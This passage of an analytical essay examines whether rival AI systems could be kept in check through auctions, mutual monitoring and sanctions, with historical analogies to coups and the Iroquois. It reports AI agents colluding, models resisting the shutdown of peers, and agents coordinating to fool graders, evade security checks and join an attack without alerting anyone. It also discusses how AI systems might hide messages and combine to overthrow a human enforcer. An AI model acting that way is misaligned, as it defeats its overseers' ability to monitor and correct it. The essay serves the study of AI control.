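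A larger share of resources doesn't necessarily give humans the power to punish, so they could ask for part of the payment in another form, such as access for inspectors, hardware that humans can switch off, or a limit on how much computing power the winner may own. Each concession would leave the AI system worse off, so it would use up part of what the system was willing to give. Competition would then directly strengthen humans as enforcers, provided that they did not trade the concessions away for more money.

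The winner also has to honour its bid after the auction. It may become more independent during the agreement, leaving humans with less to withhold if it stops paying. Humans could protect themselves by collecting payment in advance, keeping agreements short and excluding any bidder that had broken a previous one, but all of these measures need an authority that the winner cannot ignore. The model also assumes that losing bidders go on working alone, whereas a real loser might sabotage the winner or take what it had failed to buy.

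An AI system will not pay for years of human help if it expects people to take the payment and then sell the same help to its rival. Humans would also have to negotiate together, since companies or countries that undercut one another would push the price back down. The enforcer would therefore have to hold both AI systems and humans to their commitments.

### Watching and reporting on one another

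AI systems might also do some of the monitoring. Idowu and colleagues point out that thousands of AI agents could have millions of interactions a day, far more than people could review. They suggest several kinds of AI monitor. Some would observe without taking part, some would compete normally and earn a bounty for each report that an overseer confirmed, and others would disturb the environment to see whether suspicious coordination survived. Monitors could inspect systems at random as well as in response to warnings, which would make it harder for a system to behave well only when watched. Vermeer's proposed hunters would go further by deleting rogue copies.

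*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a sanctioning institution in simulated markets where two language-model agents ran rival firms. Each firm chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total production rose. The firms could increase their profits by dividing the market, with each concentrating on a different product.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, nobody regulated the firms. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a fixed computer program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as sudden moves in the same direction or one firm dominating a product. A second program then applied penalties from a published document that the researchers call a governance graph. The graph listed every status a firm could have, every penalty that could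 change that status, and every route back to good standing.

The penalties began with a warning. Repeated violations led to fines of 35 percent, 75 percent and then 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally to a temporary ban from the market. A firm that behaved better for two consecutive rounds could earn credits to reduce a fine. Each round, both firms received a notice explaining their status and how to recover.

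Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested each set of rules in 90 runs. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated each product's market had become.

| Rules | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Automatic sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

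The written ban had little overall effect, and with GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse under the ban than under no rules. Sanctions lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions, and it refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs, typically beginning around the fifth round, so firms did not simply obey from the start.

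The experiment is good evidence that graduated, predictable sanctions can change the behaviour of AI agents that ignore a written rule. It is weaker evidence that the agents competed honestly. The program punished specialisation and concentration, which the researchers also used to measure collusion, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid detection. Total profits fell by about 16 percent, which is consistent with more competition but also reflects the fines. The enforcer also had advantages that humans may lack. It monitored every decision, never hesitated to act, and faced firms that could not hide their output or attack it.

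Rivalry alone did very little to prevent collusion. The unregulated firms were direct competitors, yet 71 percent of their runs ended with strong or severe collusion. Firms became more competitive only when an outside party punished them. The detective was a simple program with no interests of its own, so the experiment does not show that rival AI systems would police one another.

The same markets tested one of Drexler's conditions, that differences between systems disrupt collusion. Without sanctions, pairs using different models had an average score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs using the same model. Different developers therefore provided no protection here. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and others in which adding agents and varying their algorithms did reduce collusion. The results are compatible, because a two-firm market cannot test the effect of adding agents. Both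 firms also wanted profit and could get more by dividing the market. Drexler's argument depends on systems having conflicting objectives, which using models from different companies does not guarantee.

Cahyono's experiment comes closer to AI systems policing one another, since each agent's job was to check its partner. Agents that had never received a reward for accepting work did not collude at all. Once collusion had formed, a 10-point penalty for each improper acceptance had no statistically significant effect. The penalty may have been too small, because 10 points would only cancel the reward for a correct verdict. When Cahyono added a message that explained the violation, collusion fell from 83 to 19 percent with GPT-6-Luna, but only from 100 to 82 percent with DeepSeek and to 86 percent with Gemini.

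Replacing one member of a colluding pair ended the collusion only if the rewards had stopped. In that case the new agent never accepted improper work, so the pair could not collude. If the rewards continued, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the replacement was a different model. Letting the agents send complete records, so that they could obey the rule, worked best. Agents that had been colluding then missed only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. An enforcer that relies on AI monitors should therefore check what it rewards them for before it looks for better monitors.

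Monitors may also become misaligned themselves. Mohseni's population model, in which misaligned variants spread unless they lose enough to sanctions, shows how this could make enforcement collapse. If humans choose the monitors from the same population that the monitors watch, and misaligned monitors report nothing, detection falls as misalignment spreads. The tipping point is

z† = 1 − x_a / (σq₀),

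where z† is the misaligned fraction of the population at which enforcement stops working, x_a is the share of resources that aligned variants leave to humans, σ is the fraction of its resources that a misaligned variant loses when caught, and q₀ is the chance of catching it when every monitor is aligned.

If aligned variants leave humans 20 percent, a misaligned variant loses half its resources when caught, and aligned monitors catch 80 percent, the tipping point is 1 − 0.2/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5.

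| Misaligned share of population | Chance of detection | Average loss to sanctions | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 80% | 40% | Decline |
| 25% | 60% | 30% | Decline |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | Hold steady |
| 75% | 20% | 10% | Spread |

When misaligned variants make up less than 50 percent of the population, they lose more to sanctions than aligned ones give to humans, so they die out. Above 50 percent, they lose less, so they spread and replace more of the aligned monitors. Enforcement could therefore appear to work for a long time and then fail quickly after a sudden change, such as a widely used update that made many systems misaligned at once. If aligned monitors caught only 50 percent of misaligned variants, the tipping point would fall to 20 percent of the population.

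Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that detection does not fall as misalignment spreads. A simple program like the one in the market experiment would qualify, as might an older model or one trained separately by a different developer. Simpler monitors would be easier to trust but might miss more, and a separately trained model could still be misaligned for different reasons.

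Rivalry could also raise the tipping point. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors never report one another, but systems with conflicting goals might do so for a bounty or to weaken a competitor. The model can be extended to include such reports. If a misaligned monitor were half as likely as an aligned one to report a violation, even an entirely misaligned population would catch 40 percent of violations, and with the other numbers unchanged the tipping point would rise from 50 to 100 percent. If misaligned monitors were only a fifth as likely to report, it would rise to 62.5 percent. The tipping point therefore depends heavily on whether misaligned systems remain rivals or protect one another from the humans above them.

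Humans have to decide what happens to the systems that monitors accuse, however good the monitors are. If the monitors could impose penalties themselves, they would become the enforcer. The market experiment suggests a way to limit their power. Its program could apply only the penalties that the researchers had written down, and it recorded each one it applied. Humans could also plant violations to test the monitors, and replace any monitor that missed too many.

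People could easily confirm some accusations. If a monitor reports that a rival has copied its own weights to a rented server, investigators can look for the files. But if it reports a hidden flaw in a rival's design for a new chip, they may need other AI systems to help them tell whether the accusation is true. Humans can judge such disputes only if they can follow the evidence or find advisers who are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

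Monitors also need to believe that humans will act on their reports. A system that exposes a powerful rival risks retaliation and depends on humans for protection. Acting on its report may also be expensive for humans, because the accused system could be running a profitable service or the monitor's own developer could be at fault. If humans ignore an accurate report to avoid that expense, other monitors will have less reason to report.

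## Would rival AI systems combine against the enforcer?

An enforcer that can delete any competitor gives all of them a shared motive to remove it, because each would be safer without it. AI systems may have this motive in common even if they disagree about everything else. Rewards and auctions that set rivals against one another therefore have to overcome it.

The strength of that motive depends on how the enforcer behaves. Suppose humans and four AI systems each hold 20 percent of all resources. Each system thinks there is a 25 percent chance that humans will eventually delete or retrain it, however well it behaves, so its expected share from obeying is 0.75 × 20 = 15 percent. A plot to remove the humans needs all four systems, has a 70 percent chance of success, and would leave each system with 25 percent if it succeeded. The expected share from joining is 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 percent, so a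 system that cares only about its own share does better by joining.

If humans deleted systems only for proven defections, an obedient system might put its risk of deletion at 5 percent. Obeying would then be worth 19, and joining the plot would be worth more only if its chance of success was above 76 percent. The power to delete systems gives the competitors less reason to unite than the expectation that humans will delete systems that have done nothing wrong.

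### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the best-known argument that AI systems would combine. Points 34 and 35 of its list of reasons to expect disaster deal with schemes that rely on several AI systems.

In point 34, Yudkowsky argues that humans can't take part in agreements between superintelligent systems. Each system would reason about the others' code to work out whether they would keep their promises, and humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, he thinks the natural outcome is that they would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

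Point 35 applies this to AI systems that check one another's work. Yudkowsky imagines one AI that designs microscopic machines and another that checks the designs for humans. The designer secretly wants as many staples as possible, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. They can collude even though they seem like ideal rivals, since neither cares about the other's goal. The designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its design through, and a checker that can verify the commitment has every reason to accept. In a version with less exotic decision theory, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. Humans see nothing wrong, but a superhuman checker can see that the new system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

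Adding checkers would do little against a bribe of this size. If ten checkers split the universe equally with the AI they check, each would get an eleventh, which is still far more than humans could offer a system whose goals have no limit.

Yudkowsky's argument is about systems intelligent enough to reason about one another's code, so the failure of today's models to do this doesn't refute it. His inference that humans would be left out altogether because they can't read the code is weaker. People make deals with companies they can't see inside, because they can collect payment first, hold collateral or sue. Humans who control chips and electricity could do much the same with an AI system. Such a deal would be cruder than one between two systems that could verify each other's promises, and it would last only as long as humans kept that control.

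### Programs that read each other's code

The idea that reading code can produce trust has a mathematical basis. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, which Salib and Goldstein use to model humans and a misaligned AI. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If they play only once, both cheat.

Suppose the players are computer programs that read each other's code before choosing. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can't be exploited, but its cooperation is fragile. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other cheat.

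*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) stud­ied a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that cheats it.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for proof about the other. They nevertheless cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

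1. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find proof that the other cooperates. Each will then cooperate, which makes S true.
2. The formal system can verify step 1 from the two programs' code, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs can use different programming languages and even, within limits, different axioms. This makes the result more relevant to systems from rival developers than a result about exact copies would be.

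FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, since FairBot could have cheated and got 3. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would cheat a program that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it cheats the unconditional cooperator. If humans kept supplying chips and electricity whatever AI systems did, they would be in the unconditional cooperator's position. An enforcer that punishes cheating at least gives the systems a reason to consider how it will respond.

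### Why present AI systems do not meet the assumptions

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They call the set-up artificial, mainly because the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability. Finding the proofs might also take far too long. Critch's version limits the length of the proofs that each program searches for, and two copies of the program cooperate if the limit is high enough. According to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI safety*, how high the limit must be is an open problem, although researchers have already built software that writes and checks cooperation proofs for pairs of simple programs.

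Neural networks fit these assumptions poorly. The code that runs a network reveals little about what it will do, because its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of weights. Levine observes that even the engineers who design such systems often cannot understand their reasoning, except by reading the text the systems produce while working on a problem. Nobody knows how to prove from the weights that a network will keep a promise. An agent's conduct also depends on its instructions, its memory and the software around it, so a rival would have to inspect those too. The rival would then need some assurance that what it inspected was real and that the developer wouldn't retrain the network afterwards.

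Simulating a rival may be easier than proving things about it. Levine describes programs that simulate their opponent and respond to what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance of acting without a simulation. If that chance is 5 percent, the chain ends after 20 levels on average. An AI system that had a rival's weights could test that rival in thousands of invented situations. This would provide evidence but not proof, because the rival might recognise a test and behave differently. Developers already guard their weights against competitors, which also makes it harder for their AI systems to learn to trust one another.

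Levine warns that AI systems transparent to one another could collude against the people they work for in ways that humans could neither match nor detect. Research on understanding neural networks might make this more likely, because a method that helps an engineer read a network could also help another AI system read it. But the same research would weaken point 34, which assumes that humans can't read the systems' code.

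### Merged goals and common origins

Two systems that distrust each other's promises might build a third to act for both. They could give it a mixture of their goals, perhaps weighted 60 to 40, and hand over all their resources. Neither would then have the means to betray the other. But each would have to specify its own goals exactly and verify that the new system had them, which human developers have not managed to do for their own goals. Current models may not even have goals definite enough to specify. If the two systems made a mistake, they could create a rival stronger than either. Training the new system might also take a lot of compute, which would give chip owners a chance to notice.

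A common origin is an easier basis for trust. Barasz and colleagues recount an old argument that two rational players who know they are alike should cooperate, because whatever one decides, the other will decide too. The argument is controversial, but it is more plausible for two copies of one model than for two strangers, because the copies have the same weights and often respond to the same situation in similar ways. This supports Mohseni's warning that copies may act as a single party.

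Two superintelligent systems can use the same reasoning methods to pursue incompatible goals, and each may correctly predict that the other will attack. Some people expect all such systems to become predictable to one another, because good reasoners should converge on the same methods. That convergence might help the systems predict one another's choices without leading them to cooperate.

### Bargaining without humans

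An alliance may not require any of these devices. A more ordinary argument has four premises:

- The AI systems have different goals, but none of them cares about humans.
- Humans hold resources that all the systems want.
- The systems can communicate with one another faster and more precisely than they can with people.
- A party that takes part in more rounds of bargaining can protect its interests better.

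The conclusion is that the systems will divide what humans have, as rival empires have divided territory while remaining hostile to each other.

Suppose humans offer one system an extra 5 percent of the world's compute to work against another, and give it a day to reply. The two systems could exchange thousands of messages in that time. The other system might hear of the offer, propose a joint seizure of human resources worth 8 percent to the first, and adjust the terms until both were satisfied. The humans would learn of the negotiation only the next morning, after the systems had agreed to act against them.

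This explains how the systems could reach a deal before humans did, but not why they would keep it. It also assumes that the systems can communicate freely, which humans can partly prevent. Humans could use AI negotiators to keep up, but they would then have to trust those negotiators.

### What could keep the plotters apart

Both arguments for an alliance assume that the AI systems care nothing for humans. Developers try to build systems that do care, and even partial success could change a system's choice. Suppose that one of the four systems in the example values resources held by humans at a fraction w of the value of its own. Obeying is then worth 15 + 20w to that system, because humans keep their 20 percent. Joining the plot is worth 17.5 + 6w, because humans keep their share only if the plot fails, which happens 30 percent of the time. Obeying is better if w is above about 0.18. A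 system that cared about humans a fifth as much as it cared about itself would therefore refuse to join, and it might warn the humans.

A larger plot is more likely to include a system that sides with humans. If each of 20 systems had a 5 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is 64 percent. That figure is probably too high, because developers use similar training methods and some of the systems may be copies, so their choices would not be fully independent. Plotters could also leave out any system they distrusted, if they could succeed without it.

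AI systems that combine against the enforcer also have to agree on how to divide what they gain. Barasz and colleagues leave open how three programs that could read each other's code would split a fixed prize when a majority decides. Suppose A and B agree to take half each. C can offer A 60 percent and keep 40. That would leave B with nothing, so it can offer C an equal split, which gives C more than 40 percent. Whatever the division, two of the three can do better by taking the third's share.

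This instability might not save humans, because the plotters could settle on equal shares as the obvious compromise, or act first and argue about shares afterwards. But a weak plotter has good reason to fear waiting, because once the humans are gone, nobody can enforce the agreement and the strongest system can turn on the rest. In the original example, a one-in-seven chance of losing everything to an ally cancels the advantage of joining. Weaker AI systems may therefore have the most to gain from keeping a human enforcer. Systems of nearly equal strength, or systems that have found a way to bind themselves to an agreement, are more likely to combine.

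If a plot can succeed without a particular system, that system may also prefer to let the others take the risk. It would avoid punishment if they failed and could still be free of the enforcer if they succeeded.

Finally, AI systems plotting against the enforcer would have to organise while humans watch them. The first message is especially risky, because a system that invites the wrong partner exposes itself. The systems might hide messages in ordinary text, but they would need a shared way to read them, which may be easiest for copies of the same model. Monitoring achieves little unless someone examines the records.

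### Models that protect other models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems will protect one another from shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, covers eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. All eight disobeyed the user to keep another model from being shut down. Nobody had told them to do this; they had only been told about their past dealings with the other model. They protected even a model they recognised as uncooperative, but did so more for cooperative ones, with rates as high as 99 percent. The models also tried harder to preserve themselves when another model was present.

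Researchers from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford assigned AI agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. In 38.3 percent of cases, the agents tried to prevent the shutdown, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relays a report from the German newspaper *Bild*. Some gave ethical reasons, and one compared a shutdown to murder if it destroyed the other system's memory or identity.

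Such behaviour could seriously weaken an enforcer that relies on AI monitors. Suppose the monitors in the earlier example from Mohseni's population model shielded 38.3 percent of the misaligned variants they would otherwise have reported. Detection would fall from 80 to about 49 percent, and the tipping point from 50 to about 19 percent of the population. The 38.3 percent rate comes from one set of tests and may not apply elsewhere, but even a much lower rate would make enforcement easier to overturn.

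Protecting a peer is different from forming an alliance with it. An ally expects something in return, but these models had no agreement with the ones they protected. A strategist would also have little reason to protect an uncooperative partner. Fortune (2026) quotes two explanations suggested by the conference paper's researchers: a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity among AI systems.

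A later replication with five of the models supports the first explanation. The models again tended to protect cooperative peers more, although the rates for some differed considerably from the original ones. The replicators then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a poor assessment. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

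Some critics think the experimental set-up produced the original result, partly because the models may have recognised that the situation was simulated, according to anintent's blog post *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, which draws on reporting by Axios. Yujin Potter, a co-author of the conference paper, has said that the team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The behaviour matters more to an enforcer than the motive until the enforcer tries to change the behaviour. If a monitor is reluctant to cause harm, a bigger reward may not change its behaviour, but different training might. The same reluctance could also make a model refuse to join a plot against people.

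### The agents that found one another

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents cooperated even though nobody had designed the incident as a test of cooperation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of what OpenAI's agents had done and thought. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the company's hacking test, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they worked together on ways to fool the program they expected to grade them. About 700 joined the attack, mostly in the hope of learning how the grading worked.

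The agents cooperated without inspecting one another's code or negotiating over how to divide the gains. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some sacrificed their own chance of success to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents leaving the work to others. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans or reporting the activity elsewhere, and no agent did so.

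These agents were not rivals, however. About 95 percent were instances of a single research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were trying to pass similar tests, and one agent's success did not hurt the others. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. The agents frequently tried to evade automated security checks but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. They aimed for better scores and had no plan to remove an enforcer. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records and couldn't rule out that it had misled them about an attack in which other instances of it took part.

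The incident weakens the hope that informers will come forward unprompted. Some agents that considered raising the alarm decided it was not their task, while others saw no easy way to reach a person. A few took their concerns to the other agents instead. But nobody had offered them a reward for reporting or shown them where to report. Developers could easily do both, and we can infer little from these agents' silence about how they would have responded if developers had.

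### When agents harm one another

The agents sometimes interfered with one another. One asked the others to leave shared files alone, then complained that another agent had changed them. Another accidentally impersonated a different agent and triggered an unwanted action. Some pressured reluctant agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results.

Very little of this helped humans. The confusion disrupted particular projects, but the attack continued, and after the impersonation some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Humans benefited more from an accident a few days earlier. On 4 July, poorly coordinated agents generated so much traffic that they caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the security investigation that followed exposed them. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the system and approved a restart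 of its experiments on 7 July, but by the next day new agents had started communicating again.

Deliberate conflict between real rivals might help humans more. A losing system could ask humans for protection and offer evidence against its opponent, and both sides would use up resources they might otherwise have turned on the enforcer. But the fight could damage networks and power supplies that people need, and the winner might take over the loser's computers and become harder to punish than either had been. Humans would need to intervene before that happened, and the losing system would have to expect better treatment from them than from the winner.

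## What does history show about controlling armed rivals?

Rulers need armies to hold off their enemies, but an army strong enough to do that can also depose the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites an estimate that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

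Many rulers have paid and commanded rival armed forces, much as humans today own the machines that AI systems run on. Weaker peoples living between empires commanded neither side, so their experience is a better guide to a time when AI systems need humans less.

### Keeping a second army

To guard against a coup, a ruler can build another armed force outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less frequent. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

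De Bruin later expanded the work into a book. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to trace the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Many earlier studies had concentrated on rulers who survived, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing had saved them, so she also included rulers who fell.

A second armed force could stop a coup by making it harder to organise, since commanders of separate forces rarely meet. It could also resist the plotters, who might disband it if they won. According to The Strategy Bridge's review of her book, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found that resistance mattered much more than difficulty in organising. Several of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion among AI systems, such as narrow communication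 channels, make plots harder to organise. De Bruin's cases suggest that giving some systems a reason to resist may matter more. A monitor would have a reason to resist if it expected to lose its compute after a successful plot, unless the plotters could credibly promise it a share.

A ruler who creates a second armed force is most at risk in its first year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 2 percent. If a second force cuts the success rate to 30 percent but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year, the risk is 2.4 percent that year and 1.2 percent in later years.

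De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup, which would explain some or all of the extra attempts. The kind of force may also matter. Coup attempts were more common after rulers created militias or intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built up paramilitary police and stayed in power. But Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard in Ghana, and soldiers overthrew him in 1966.

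Albrecht is more sceptical in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*. He studied the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that coups became rarer, but a ruler's risk of being overthrown in one stayed constant over a long time in office, even in autocracies that had taken precautions. This does not necessarily contradict De Bruin, because Albrecht studied one region and a wider set of precautions, and the rulers in most danger may take the most precautions. He also found that plotters tended to strike just after a change of ruler or when a ruler had been in office so long that their power was weakening. Human control of AI might likewise be weakest when a government or a company's leadership changes.

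A second army can also turn a coup into a civil war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that having a second army makes it more likely. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that became a civil war.

### How Sudan's ruler lost both armies

In Sudan, the dictator Omar al-Bashir relied on the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that fought rebels for his government for years. In 2019 it joined the regular army in overthrowing him (Bolte 2023, *Why Militia Politics Is Preventing Democratization and Stability in Sudan*). Bashir had controlled appointments and official pay, but the group's leaders had acquired gold mines, so he was no longer their only source of money. The group failed as a counterweight to the army because neither force was willing to defend him against the other.

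The coup left two independent armed forces in the capital, with unclear lines of authority between them and the civilian government. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ambivalence About Sudan’s Conflict* (2023) argues that this made a contest for power inevitable. Civilians benefited from the rivalry at first. Kurtz's *Power Relations in Sudan after the Fall of Bashir* (2024) credits it with making a shared civilian and military government possible. But although the civilians could offer legitimacy, they had no force of their own to punish either side. The military seized full power in October 2021, and in April 2023 the Rapid Support Forces attacked the army in Khartoum, starting a war.

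Sudan shows that rivals can remove the party above them even if they trust each other only briefly. It also gives less reason to hope that a later fight between the rivals would restore that party, because the war did not return power to Bashir or to the civilians.

### When a strong army stays loyal

McMahon and Slantchev argue that scholars usually leave the enemy out of the guardianship dilemma. A general who overthrows the ruler still has to fight whoever was threatening the country.

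In their model, the ruler gives a general an army, the general decides whether to attempt a coup, and an outside enemy then attacks whoever is in power. Let A be the army's effective strength, which is its resources multiplied by the general's competence, and let the ruler's own guard have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability A/(A + 1), and the army defeats an enemy of strength T with probability A/(A + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving the ruler is worth b, and attempting a coup costs c. The general stays loyal if

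b × A/(A + T) ≥ A/(A + 1) × A/(A + T) − c.

A stronger enemy reduces the value of both ruling and serving, since the general may not survive to enjoy either, but the losses from a coup stay the same. The table uses b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, the values in the paper's illustrations.

| Army's strength | Enemy's strength | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice | Army's chance against the enemy |
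|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loyalty | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | Loyalty | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | −0.08 | Loyalty | 33% |

A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can choose an army that will stay loyal, so coups never happen in this version of the model. Against a weak enemy, this means accepting a somewhat weaker defence, unless the ruler gives the general more to lose. If serving were worth 0.5 instead of 0.25, even the army in the top row would stay loyal. Saddam Hussein recruited heavily for his security forces from Iraq's Sunni Arab minority, whose members had a stake in his rule.

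The problem arises when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who prepares for a strong enemy but meets a weak one faces a coup, while a ruler who prepares for a weak enemy but meets a strong one has a loyal army that will probably lose.

Humans who used some AI systems to guard against others could easily have this problem, because the guards might understand the rival systems better than any human. The guards could exaggerate the threat to obtain more compute, then use it against the people who supplied it. Independent estimates of the threat would help. But the model assumes that the enemy attacks whoever rules, so even an accurate estimate would not keep a guard loyal if the guard could make peace with the rival systems once the humans were gone.

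McMahon and Slantchev also conclude from their model that a ruler should hire the most competent general available and limit the army's resources, because resources cost money and competence does not. This contradicts a common claim that rulers should choose incompetent generals for safety. For AI, it would mean using a highly capable system with little compute. But the ruler in the model can observe a general's competence exactly, whereas an AI system might hide some of its abilities.

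### How AI systems differ from soldiers

A ruler who suspected an officer usually had to choose between trusting him and losing his services. Humans have options with an AI system they control that no ruler had with a soldier. They can pause it during an investigation without losing its skills, test copies of it in thousands of invented crises, and retrain it if it fails.

Rebel officers had to recruit one another person by person, but copies of one AI model may all be willing to join a plot, which would make it easier to organize. Copies might also make a poor counterweight to one another. The second armed forces that De Bruin studied resisted coups because they had their own interests to protect, and copies may not have separate interests.

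Developers replace AI models far more often than rulers create armies. If an AI system sees its successor as a threat, each release could give it a reason to act before it loses its position, much as a new army could for existing soldiers. The comparison is loose, because soldiers resented losing pay and status, and current AI systems may have no similar concern.

The largest difference from the AI case is that rulers and soldiers had similar abilities. A ruler could understand a plot once someone described it, and the plotters needed food, sleep and other people's obedience. De Bruin's findings are therefore most relevant to AI systems that humans can understand and that still depend on people. They provide little evidence about a system that could outplan its overseers and supply itself.

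### The Iroquois between two empires

In 1684, the Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations living between New France and the English colonies. France and England both claimed authority over their land. That year, the governor of New France marched towards them with nearly 1,000 French soldiers and several hundred Indigenous fighters, but hunger and sickness stopped his army. According to the history *Iroquoia*, an Onondaga leader named Otreouti told him that the confederacy depended on neither empire and would trade with whomever it chose.

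The confederacy could not always enforce that claim. French-led armies destroyed many of its villages in the following years, and the English gave it little help. In 1701 the confederacy made peace. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Great Peace of Montreal, 1701*, it agreed to stay neutral in wars between England and France and to accept a French settlement at Detroit, in return for free trade and cheaper French goods. More than forty years of relative peace followed.

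The Haudenosaunee held territory between the empires, controlled routes between European traders and hunters farther west, and could lend warriors to either side. This gave them bargaining power, though much less than an enforcer needs. They could punish an empire for mistreating them by helping its rival, but they could not make both empires obey a rule. Their own nations also competed for European trade, and leaders exaggerated the violence and drinking in neighbouring villages to discourage traders from travelling on.

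By 1756 the Haudenosaunee feared that whichever empire won would "become their Masters not their deliverers", as Peter Wraxall, New York's secretary for Indian affairs, reported (Allen, *Peter Wraxall*). They had no way to keep the two sides equal.

France's Indigenous allies faced a similar choice in 1760, when more than 18,000 British troops were closing in on Montreal. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaties of Peace and Neutrality (1701-1760)* describes how British officials persuaded them to stand aside by promising that they would be safe and, for some, that they would keep their lands. New France surrendered within days. The allies had about 800 warriors and probably could not have saved it, so each group did well to seek terms while Britain still had a reason to offer them.

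France gave up its claims in 1763. An EBSCO reference article describes this as the loss of the "fulcrum" on which the Iroquois had kept the balance. Britain, now the only bidder in terms of Mohseni's auction model, no longer had to compete with French gifts and trade, and it cut its presents to Indigenous allies, causing hardship.

The confederacy kept some influence for a time because it still had land and warriors, and Britain wanted help keeping the peace in the west. The historian Michael Mullin describes it as still central to British policy in 1766, after Britain's war with other Indigenous nations. In 1763 Britain had also closed land west of the Alleghenies to settlers, but only "for the present" and largely for its own purposes. The American Revolution then gave the Haudenosaunee two rival powers to bargain with again. Their attempt at neutrality failed, and having two rivals did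 not protect them in 1783, when Britain and the United States left them out of the peace talks.

### The division of Africa

European states were old enemies, yet they divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. Some people who expect rival AI systems to combine against humans cite this as a warning.

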